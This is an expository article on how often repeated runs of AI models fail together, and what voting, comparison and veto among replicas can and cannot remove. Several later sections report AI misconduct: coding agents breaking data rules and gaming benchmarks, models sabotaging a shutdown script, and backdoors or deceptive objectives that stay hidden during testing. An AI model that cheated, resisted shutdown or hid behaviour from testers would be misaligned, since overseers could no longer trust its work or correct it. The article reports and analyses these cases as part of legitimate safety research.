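The general result depends only on m, the probability that the model's own answer is wrong, and h, the probability that a hardware fault corrupts one replica's answer. Assume that hardware faults affect the replicas independently and that every corrupted answer is wrong.

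- A single replica gives a wrong answer with probability m + h − mh, which is very nearly m + h.
- A pair passes a wrong answer if the model is wrong and both machines are sound, with probability m(1 − h)². It could also do so if both machines failed in exactly the same way, but the probability of that is at most h².

With the invented values m = 0.01 and h = 0.00000001, a single replica is wrong with probability 0.01000001, and the pair passes a wrong answer with probability 0.01. The second replica catches nearly all the hardware errors, but they account for only about one in a million wrong answers.

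On sound hardware, h is zero and both probabilities equal m. Exact replicas, however many, give no protection against the model's own errors, because they all calculate the same wrong answer from the same weights.

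## How far AI errors are systematic

Exact replicas repeat every mistake the model makes. But operators usually sample a model's outputs randomly, so one copy may get right what another gets wrong. Their shared training could still make sampled replicas fail together. Researchers can test this by running one model many times on the same input and checking whether the same error recurs.

Two runs of a model can both fail on a question without giving the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gets the year of a battle wrong on every run, so θ(x) = 1. It might answer 1742 each time, or it might answer 1742, then 1751, then 1738. A comparator would pass the repeated answer but stop the scattered ones. A full measurement therefore includes both how often another run fails and how often it gives the same wrong answer.

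Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the chance that another run fails. Two runs both fail with probability E[θ²] and one run fails with probability E[θ], so

P(second run fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ²] / E[θ].

For example, if the probability θ that a run fails is 0.5 on a fifth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, 10 percent of runs fail overall. But if one run fails, a second run on the same input has a 50 percent chance of failing too.

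### Bias and variance in one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made the most direct attempt to measure this. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance, the scatter of individual runs around that average. Statisticians usually apply this split to many retrainings of a model, but Hägele and colleagues applied it to many runs of one trained model, which is also what sampled replicas are.

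Their measure for programming tasks shows how the split works. The model's code scores 1 on a software test if it passes and 0 if it fails. Let θ be the proportion of runs in which the code fails the test.

1. The average score is 1 − θ. It falls short of the target, 1, by θ, so bias² is θ².
2. The individual scores scatter around the average with variance θ(1 − θ).
3. The sum is θ² + θ(1 − θ) = θ, which is the failure rate.

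If a model fails a test with probability θ = 0.9, variance makes up 10 percent of its error on that test. If θ = 0.2, variance makes up 80 percent. Over many equally weighted tests, the share of error due to bias is E[θ²]/E[θ], which equals the probability that a second run fails a test that the first run failed. Hägele and colleagues report variance divided by total error, which they call error-incoherence. If error-incoherence is 0.3, a second run will pass 30 percent of the tests that the first run failed.

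They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all released in 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (500 real software problems) and questions about a model's own attitudes, for example to being switched off. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version of the split, but squared errors gave the same trends.

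Each question had at least 30 samples, enough for the overall averages to settle. For the science and knowledge questions, the 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the input, so replicas that receive identical prompts would probably vary somewhat less.

#### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

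In every setting, the share of variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs that happened to be longer than the median had much less consistent errors than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. However, asking a model to reason longer slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4.

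The effect of model size, by contrast, depended on question difficulty. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models were also more accurate, so their variance could fall even where it made up a larger share of their error.

In a separate experiment, tiny networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. But these networks made no random draws when tested, so the variance apparently came from their different starting points. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when one model repeats the same task.

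#### Averaging up to 32 runs

Hägele and colleagues also tested how averaging over more samples affects error. They took 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question. In each sample the model gave a probability for every answer option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples. Variance fell as 1/E, where E is the number of samples in a group, and bias stayed the same.

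This result is expected in theory for independent samples. Averaging 32 of them leaves all of the bias and about 3 percent of the variance. Suppose bias and variance each made up half of the original error. Averaging 32 runs would then leave 0.5 + 0.5/32 = 0.516 of that error. Bias would make up 97 percent of what was left, so even a thousand more runs could remove only about 3 percent of the remaining error.

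The experiment measured errors in probabilities, not the rate of wrong final answers. Hägele and colleagues also point out that averaging is impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and start again.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the study's measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, though it was hardly ever wrong. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to everything. A co-author replied that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply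 for AI alignment.

The narrower meaning is the useful one for replicas because the share of variance is the largest fraction of the errors that extra runs could remove. An operator also needs the total error, which the critic's example rightly brings in, to know how much error there is to remove.

They also disagreed about model size. The critic thought most of the experiments showed that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. For Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, for example, consistency improved with size on four of the five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, answered that two of the three main comparisons show consistency falling as intelligence rises. But one of those two is the experiment with tiny networks, and the other is a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence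 and coherence. Neither involves repeated runs of a language model on one input, so the critic seems to have the better case on this narrow point.

The finding about length largely survived the dispute. The critic accepted that the paper could honestly have reported it, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding in their revised blog post. One commenter thought it trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes, but difficulty alone can't explain the difference between longer and shorter runs on the same question.

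Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, raised a different objection. A perfectly consistent agent may give conflicting answers if a question has several reasonable readings, or if the agent doesn't care which option it picks. They wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clear-cut desirable answers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

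Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position in all 20 runs on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. They averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues designed the method to flag only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that these models are fully consistent. They also reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

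Ambiguity is a smaller problem for questions with a fixed right answer, such as those in GPQA. A model can also hold one position and be wrong, as when it gives the same false answer 20 times.

### Repeated runs of agents in 2026

The models in Hägele and colleagues' study are more than a year old, and results from newer agents are less uniform. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so much of the variation must have come from sources such as rounding and server load.

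Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of successful runs. Over five runs, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. All the models scored low, so agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

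A later test of a stronger agent had a very different result. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks, which involve operating ordinary desktop programs, at the lowest reasoning setting. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the five, and the other six in none. Of its 32 failures in 250 runs, 30 were on the six tasks it never solved.

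These counts give the chance that another run of the same task fails once one has failed. Of the 32 failures, 30 were on never-solved tasks, where the other four runs also failed, and two were isolated failures, where the other four runs succeeded. The chance is therefore (30 × 4)/(32 × 4), or 94 percent. The first two rows of the table come from this experiment and from a repetition with a faster connection between agent and desktop. The other rows come from *MortarBench* (2026), a test of questions about mortgage applications. If failures were independent of the input, the two columns would match.

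| Model and task | One run fails | Second fails after first fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 13% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks, faster connection | 13% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mortgage questions | 23% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5, mortgage questions | 23% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B, mortgage questions | 68% | 86% |

The mortgage figures come from asking each question twice with different sets of documents. The test therefore resembles data diversity more than identical reruns, and repeated runs on the same documents might well agree more. *MortarBench* concludes that most of the errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but the figures don't quite establish this. A model that answered easy questions correctly and guessed at random on hard ones would also fail repeatedly on the hard ones, though with different wrong answers.

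Faulty test questions can also be mistaken for systematic errors. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all reached the same best score, 91.6 percent, on the 50 desktop tasks. They may have failed on the same tasks, and some of those tasks may be impossible or wrongly marked. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

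The repeated desktop runs differed from one another. On one spreadsheet task, all five succeeded but took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 rounds of actions. Tandem's process pairs survived many bugs because the backup's execution differed from the primary's. The desktop agent's executions also differed, but it still failed on the same tasks.

Task length may explain part of the contrast with the earlier models. The desktop tasks took GPT-6 Astra about 90 seconds and six rounds of actions on average. On the longer tasks in OSWorld2, a successor test, it needed about 15 minutes and 43 rounds, and its score at the same setting fell from 91 to 68 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues report repeated runs only for the short tasks. If the length effect that Hägele and colleagues found also applies to newer agents, failures on the longer tasks should repeat less often from run to run.

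*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results on much harder tasks for an agent built on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The agent passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 every time. The 63 tasks it never passed accounted for about nine in ten of its failures. Most failures therefore recurred in every run, but on half of the tasks the agent could pass, the result varied between runs.

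Such measurements are not very stable themselves. In the same evaluation, results varied between runs on 25 percent of the 87 tasks in one series. Another series with the same configuration used 50 of those tasks, and results varied on 46 percent of them.

### When the wrong answer itself comes back

Tests with many possible wrong answers show most clearly whether two failed runs made the same mistake. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that can process images, including GPT-5.4, had to follow lines through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. Random guessing would almost never produce a match.

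*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) reports even more repetition in a small model that reads text from images. When the model misread the same piece of text twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.6 percent for a simulated reader that made errors independently.

Averaging many runs does little to correct systematic errors. In *PromptNCE* (2026), researchers asked a model ten times to estimate how strongly pairs of words are associated. The rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.86 with one another, but only about 0.43 with the true ranking. Averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the true ranking to 0.44.

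Whether errors coincide also depends on the form of the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options, with AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28 percent of the GPQA cases for every experimenter who ran them, even with different prompts. On AIME, the wrong answers were often different numbers or unreadable, so a comparator would have stopped many of them.

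Some of the repetition on GPQA came from the layout of the options rather than from a false belief. A smaller version of the model tended to avoid option D whatever answer was there, and its accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the options. They also found that a few questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All these measurements use inputs written or collected without looking for the model's weak points. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails and keeps them. The average of θ over a test set can then be far lower than θ on the attacker's inputs.

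Suppose a model produces a dangerous output with probability 0.9 on one input in 100,000 and never on the others. Its average failure probability is 0.000009, so a tester would probably call it safe. An attacker who finds one of the bad inputs, however, succeeds against a single copy 90 percent of the time. If every sampled replica must produce the dangerous output, the attacker still succeeds 81 percent of the time against two replicas and 73 percent against three. Similarly, anyone who knew the affected pairs of numbers could have made two flawed Pentiums fail together at will.

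An attacker can also exploit an input on which the model fails only occasionally, by submitting it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. With θ = 0.01, it is 63 percent after 100 attempts.

Replicas help against this. If two of them must fail on the same attempt, the chance per attempt falls to 0.01² = 0.0001, and the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts for a 63 percent chance of success. The delay helps if the operator limits or notices attempts, but it helps much less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the model and look for inputs with a higher θ.

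*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that language models remain vulnerable to some attacks of this kind despite great efforts to prevent them. But it gives no success rates, and Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their measurements. Even an average success rate over many attacks would not show how systematic the failures are, because a rate of 10 percent could mean that one attack in ten works every time or that every attack works one time in ten. Two replicas would hardly hinder the first kind of attack, but they would cut the success rate of the second to 1 percent.

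### Flaws that every copy has learned

Every copy of a model has the flaws that training left in its weights, but a flaw may not appear on every run. Graham and colleagues tested models that other researchers had deliberately spoiled by training them further on a narrow set of bad examples. When asked to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position in all 20 runs, but a version that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions.

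The spoiled models took between about 1.1 and 2.3 times as many positions per question as the recent commercial models. But their flaws may not be typical of those that arise in ordinary training. The two most inconsistent models had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on school mathematics, which suggests wider damage. Two others had learned to slant answers about economics, and mixing harmless material into their training data made them as consistent as the original. A flaw learned alongside a large body of ordinary data might therefore appear more consistently.

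Some flaws introduced in training depend on the input rather than chance. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a "backdoor", an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Replicas doing the same task receive the same prompt, so the trigger reaches all of them. Testers could run the model thousands of times without the trigger and never see the behaviour.

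#### How often agents break the rules

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, with written rules about which data they could use. Three agents, each on two models, did the task 52 times per model under fixed settings, for a total of 312 runs. Ten runs, or 3.2 percent, broke the data rules. The researchers describe only what the delivered code did and make no claim about the agents' intent.

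Because the same task was repeated so many times, 0.032 is a direct estimate of θ, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. If the rate were the same for all six, both runs would break the rules in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs. Comparing runs might therefore catch much of this cheating, if the comparison could distinguish a breach from the ordinary differences between programs.

Choosing the best of several runs has the opposite effect. The ten rule-breaking runs included the seven highest scores of all 312. At the average rate, there is a 9 percent chance that at least one of three runs breaks the rules (1 − 0.968³), and an operator who kept the highest score would probably pick that run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this by rejecting the rule-breaking runs before choosing.

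In other tests, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 7 of 164 attempts (4 percent) on one set of tasks, and one family of agents gamed the task in up to 47.9 percent of cases on DeltaML-Bench. These figures are averages over several tasks, so they don't show how often two copies would both cheat on the same task. At the highest DeltaML-Bench rate, both could cheat anywhere from 23 percent of the time (0.479², if the rate was the same on every task) to 47.9 percent (if the agents always cheated on some tasks and never on the others).

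Instructions can greatly change such rates. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which agents exploited a public set of answers sooner when a user pressed them for higher scores, and mostly stopped when told not to use it. Graham and colleagues recount a similar case in which models often sabotaged a script that would have switched them off before they finished their work, but largely stopped resisting once told in the prompt that shutdown took priority. Copies with the same instructions would share whatever tendency those instructions produce.

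#### A consistent unwanted objective

A model might also have learned an objective that its developers did not intend. Sohl-Dickstein counts this as bias, because such a model would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome. In reply to a similar argument, the LessWrong critic said that a deceptive model would look harmless while anyone was measuring it. Both can be right, because the behaviour would resemble a backdoor, with θ near 0 in tests and much higher in the situations that trigger it.

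The study by Hägele and colleagues can't show how likely this is. They believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, would come to account for most of the error as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but reinforces the mistaken objective.

### Too few runs to see rare failures

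The evidence supports the premise that AI errors are systematic for many short tasks. Misread images, wrong estimates and failures on brief desktop jobs tend to recur when the same model tries again. The evidence supports it less well for long reasoning, tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, and occasional rule-breaking.

Hardly any of these errors are dangerous outputs in the sense that matters for a safety margin. Dangerous outputs are presumably much rarer, and most of the studies used too few runs to measure them. If a model produces one with probability 0.01 on a certain input, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5 percent in five runs, 18 percent in 20 and 26 percent in 30. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 300 runs of that single input, or 150,000 runs for a test with as many tasks as SWE-bench.

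## What voting among copies of one model removes

Voting among sampled replicas removes errors that a model makes only occasionally. On inputs where the model is wrong more often than right, extra votes make a wrong output more likely. The benefit therefore depends on how θ(x), the probability that one run fails on input x, varies across inputs.

Like Eckhardt and Lee's model, the calculations below assume that runs on the same input fail independently. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) checked this assumption against public records of a small Llama model that attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. After adjustment for each problem's difficulty, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007, so when these copies failed together, it was almost entirely because they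 faced the same difficult problem.

### Votes between two answers

Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as approving or rejecting a payment, and an odd number of copies vote.

1. On input x, each copy is wrong with probability θ(x), so the expected share of wrong votes is θ(x).
2. As the number of copies grows, the law of large numbers brings the actual share of wrong votes ever closer to θ(x).
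3. If θ(x) is below one half, the probability that the right answer wins approaches 1. If θ(x) is above one half, the probability that the wrong answer wins approaches 1.
4. Averaged over all inputs, the error rate of the vote approaches the fraction of inputs with θ(x) above one half. Any inputs at exactly one half remain a coin toss and add half their share.

A large vote in effect rounds each θ(x) to 0 or 1. This removes the rare mistakes on easy inputs, but also the lucky successes on hard ones.

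The error rate doesn't always move steadily towards this limit. Replacing one vote with three changes the probability of error on an input by −θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ), so errors become less likely if θ is below one half and more likely if it is above. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) extends the formula to any number of votes. As votes are added, the probability of error keeps changing on inputs with θ close to one half long after it has settled on the others, so these inputs can reverse an early trend in the overall error rate.

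In one of Liu's examples, a hypothetical model is right 80 percent of the time on three-fifths of the inputs and 30 percent of the time on the rest, so a single copy is right 60 percent of the time overall. Three votes raise this to 62.4 percent and five to 63.0 percent, but adding more votes brings it back down towards 60 percent. Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions also rose and then fell as the number of votes increased.

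Liu proves that running each test input J times is enough to work out the accuracy of votes with up to J copies. It is not enough, in general, to predict the accuracy of votes with more copies, however many inputs the test contains.

### Three models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time

Consider three invented models:

- The scattered model fails with probability 0.1 on every input.
- The fixed model always fails on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest.
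- The mixed model fails with probability 0.9 on 8 percent of the inputs and 0.03 on the others.

All three models are wrong on about 10 percent of single runs. For the mixed model, the exact figure is 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.0996. A vote among three copies fails on a given input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, the formula for triple redundancy. Averaging this over the inputs gives the second row of the table.

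| Copies voting | Scattered model | Fixed model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 10% | 8.0% |
| Limit | 0% | 10% | 8% |

On the mixed model's easy inputs, voting among three copies cuts the probability of error from 0.03 to 0.0026, but on its difficult inputs it raises that probability from 0.9 to 0.972. Three copies therefore get almost all the benefit voting can give this model, and a hundred copies would do no better.

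GPT-6 Astra came close to the fixed model on its short desktop tasks, since nearly all its failures were on six of the 50 tasks, which it never solved. If the five runs of each task could have voted on the outcome, the majority would still have failed on those six, so voting would have lowered the failure rate only from 12.8 percent to 12 percent.

Bay and Yearick explain that the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between them, describes how precisely repeated runs estimate an average score. It doesn't give the accuracy of a vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses the formula to convert attempts into "effective" votes, so that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 votes.

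Suppose a fourth model fails with probability 0.66 on 15.1 percent of inputs and never on the others. Like the mixed model, it is wrong on 10 percent of single runs, and two copies are both wrong on 6.6 percent of inputs, so the correlation between copies is the same. Yet a vote among three copies raises its error rate to about 11 percent, and votes among more copies bring it closer to 15.1 percent. Two runs per example therefore can't determine the gain from voting exactly, but *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses them to set bounds on it.

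### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Bay and Yearick prove that adding runs to the vote makes the result settle on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the vote fails, even if the runs vary widely.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time and each of two wrong answers 35 percent of the time. In a large vote, one of the wrong answers will almost certainly win. If two copies have to agree, both give the right answer 9 percent of the time and both give the same wrong answer 24.5 percent of the time. They disagree the remaining 66.5 percent of the time, so a comparator would often stop them, but the answers it lets through are more often wrong than right.

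Now suppose the model is still right 30 percent of the time, but its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, with 10 percent each. A large vote will pick the right answer, even though θ is 0.7. Voting among many answers can therefore succeed at a higher error rate than voting between two.

The small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, but the right answer was its most frequent one on 45 percent. A single run was right about 27 percent of the time. Voting among 64 copies raised accuracy to about 45 percent, and adding more copies hardly changed it. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88 percent of the problems, but a vote cannot select a right answer that is not the most frequent.

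Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions, drawing 64 answers per question from each of two older models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 and 65.7 percent of the questions, respectively. If a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, a single copy has a 20 percent chance of being right, but a large vote will almost always choose the wrong answer.

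Strong agreement wasn't a reliable sign of a right answer either. On the questions where the copies agreed most, the winning answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for the first model and only 28.6 percent for the second. The second model did better when its copies agreed less. These were weak models on difficult questions, so the figures are weak evidence about how far to trust agreement among stronger models.

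### Comparison and veto rules

An operator who would rather have no output than a wrong one can require the copies to agree. For the mixed model, again with two possible answers, the results are:

| Rule | Wrong output | No output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Three copies, majority vote | 8.0% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Two copies must agree | 6.6% | 6.8% | 86.6% |
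| Three copies must agree | 5.8% | 10.2% | 84.0% |

The pair passes a wrong output only if both copies are wrong, which happens with probability E[θ²] = 0.08 × 0.9² + 0.92 × 0.03² = 0.0656. Compared with a single copy, it blocks wrong outputs on 3.4 percent of tasks and correct ones on another 3.4 percent. Adding a third copy that can also block outputs stops wrong ones on only another 0.7 percent of tasks and correct ones on another 2.7 percent.

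Requiring all copies to agree has a better limit than majority voting, because with enough copies the only wrong outputs that get through are on inputs where θ is exactly 1. The mixed model has no such inputs, so its error rate falls towards zero, but it falls slowly and correct outputs are lost as copies are added. With ten copies, the system is still wrong on 2.8 percent of inputs and correct on only 68 percent.

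The same arithmetic applies to a safety check in which any copy can veto a proposed act. Here θ(x) is the probability that one copy fails to object to a dangerous act x. If θ varies as in the mixed model, three copies let through 5.8 percent of dangerous acts, compared with 10 percent for one copy.

When any one copy can stop an act, adding copies also blocks more harmless acts. Suppose each copy wrongly objects to a harmless act with probability 0.02, independently of the others. One copy then stops 2 percent of harmless acts, and three stop 5.9 percent (1 − 0.98³). If an agent proposes a million harmless acts and a thousand dangerous ones, the two extra copies block about 41 more dangerous acts and about 39,000 more harmless ones, or more than 900 false stops for each dangerous act prevented. That might be acceptable if a stop only means that a person takes a quick look, but probably not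 if it halts a factory.

False alarms can be systematic too. If all the copies flag the same 2 percent of harmless acts every time, adding more copies produces no extra false stops. The number of extra false stops depends on how much the false alarms vary between copies, just as the benefit of adding copies depends on how much their failures vary.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result from voting among copies is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, correctly making all 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution.

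The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning before it answers. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 per move. A single copy would therefore almost certainly make a mistake within the first several thousand moves. For each move, the system worked as follows:

1. Several copies received the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Each had to return the next move and the position it would produce.
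2. The system discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asked for another.
3. It counted identical replies as votes for the same candidate and kept asking until one candidate was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It carried out the winning move and used the new position for the next step.

This is a first-to-ahead-by-k rule, with k = 3. It usually settles an easy move with three votes and needs more only when the copies disagree.

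#### The probability of a correct step

Let p be the probability that a copy's reply is correct, and assume that all the wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct reply k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout turns it into a sequence that ends with the wrong reply k votes ahead. The original sequence contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the odds that the correct reply wins:

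P(correct step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With k = 3 and p = 0.9, the probability is 1/(1 + (1/9)³) = 0.9986. With p = 0.4, it is 1/(1 + 1.5³) = 0.23, which is worse than asking one copy. Raising k to 6 would lower it to 0.08.

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, about one step in a billion goes wrong, so a run of a million steps has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing an error. With k = 2, the run would succeed only about 35 percent of the time. The k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only modestly more votes per step.

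These figures assume that every step has the same p. A single step with p = 0.4 and one dominant wrong reply would have cut the chance of a perfect run to at most 23 percent. The perfect run is therefore fairly good evidence that the model did not favour a wrong move on any step of this task.

#### Why the task suits voting

Each step has exactly one correct reply, so the system can compare replies character by character. The prompt also contains a complete strategy. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the copy moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. The copy doesn't have to plan anything, and it sees none of the history that might confuse it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out instructions reliably over a very long task.

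#### Correlated errors

Before the full run, the model answered 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. With about ten errors in each pass, this rules out a large overlap between the errors, but the test could easily miss a few error-prone steps among a million.

In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on some steps. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, this should have happened on no more than one or two. It happened much more often when the researchers counted long replies, and more often still when they used software that repaired badly formatted ones. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the model had become confused and kept reconsidering the position. Discarding these replies reduced coinciding errors more than it reduced the average error rate.

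Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in two sample replies the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. Both replies moved disk 13 onto it. But they described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as two candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have added these wrong votes together against the correct reply. Further sampling confirmed that the correct reply was still the most frequent.

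#### From fixed steps to open-ended work

In an open-ended task, two good replies may be worded completely differently, and the steps may be unclear. Meyerson and colleagues leave planning a task to future work, apart from a preliminary experiment with multiplication. In that experiment, copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into smaller ones, and other copies voted on which proposal or answer to use. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

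This removes the need for identical replies and a ready-made plan, but a multiplication still has only one right answer. A vote on an essay or a business decision would need a different definition of error. If the copies judging the proposals share a mistaken preference, their votes would reinforce it.

### Where the gains level off

Researchers call voting among sampled answers self-consistency, a name Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 answers in early tests raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, removing about two-fifths of its errors. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) report the same 17.9-point gain and say voting helps because reasoning mistakes differ between samples. They expect little benefit where a model lacks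 a fact, because every sample then fails in the same way.

Stronger models make fewer errors, so voting has fewer to remove. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right 98 percent of the time, and accuracy rose to 99.2 percent with three answers and 99.6 percent with fifteen. Loo considers the gain too small for fifteen times the computing. It looks better in terms of safety, because the error rate fell by four-fifths, though only from at most ten wrong answers to at most two. A second model chose among the answers, so this wasn't a plain vote. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best with about ten answers and slightly worse with more than fifteen.

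Voting barely changed the accuracy of newer models in a test on contracts. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models judge whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement, and compared single answers with votes among three identical requests. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Jev, a cheaper system that isn't a general language model, the change was between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. With only 30 questions, none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to each question all twelve times it was asked, so voting could not have changed its results.

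| Model and test | Copies | One copy wrong | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, school mathematics | 40 | 43.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 15 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts | 3 | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, contracts | 3 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The rows differ in the number of copies and the kind of task as well as the model, so they don't show that voting always helps newer models less. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so errors can scatter among them. The contract questions have only two, and some depend on a judgement that the model may make the same way every time.

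#### The effect of reasoning

Most current models reason at length before answering, and this changes their errors in two ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five tests eight times.

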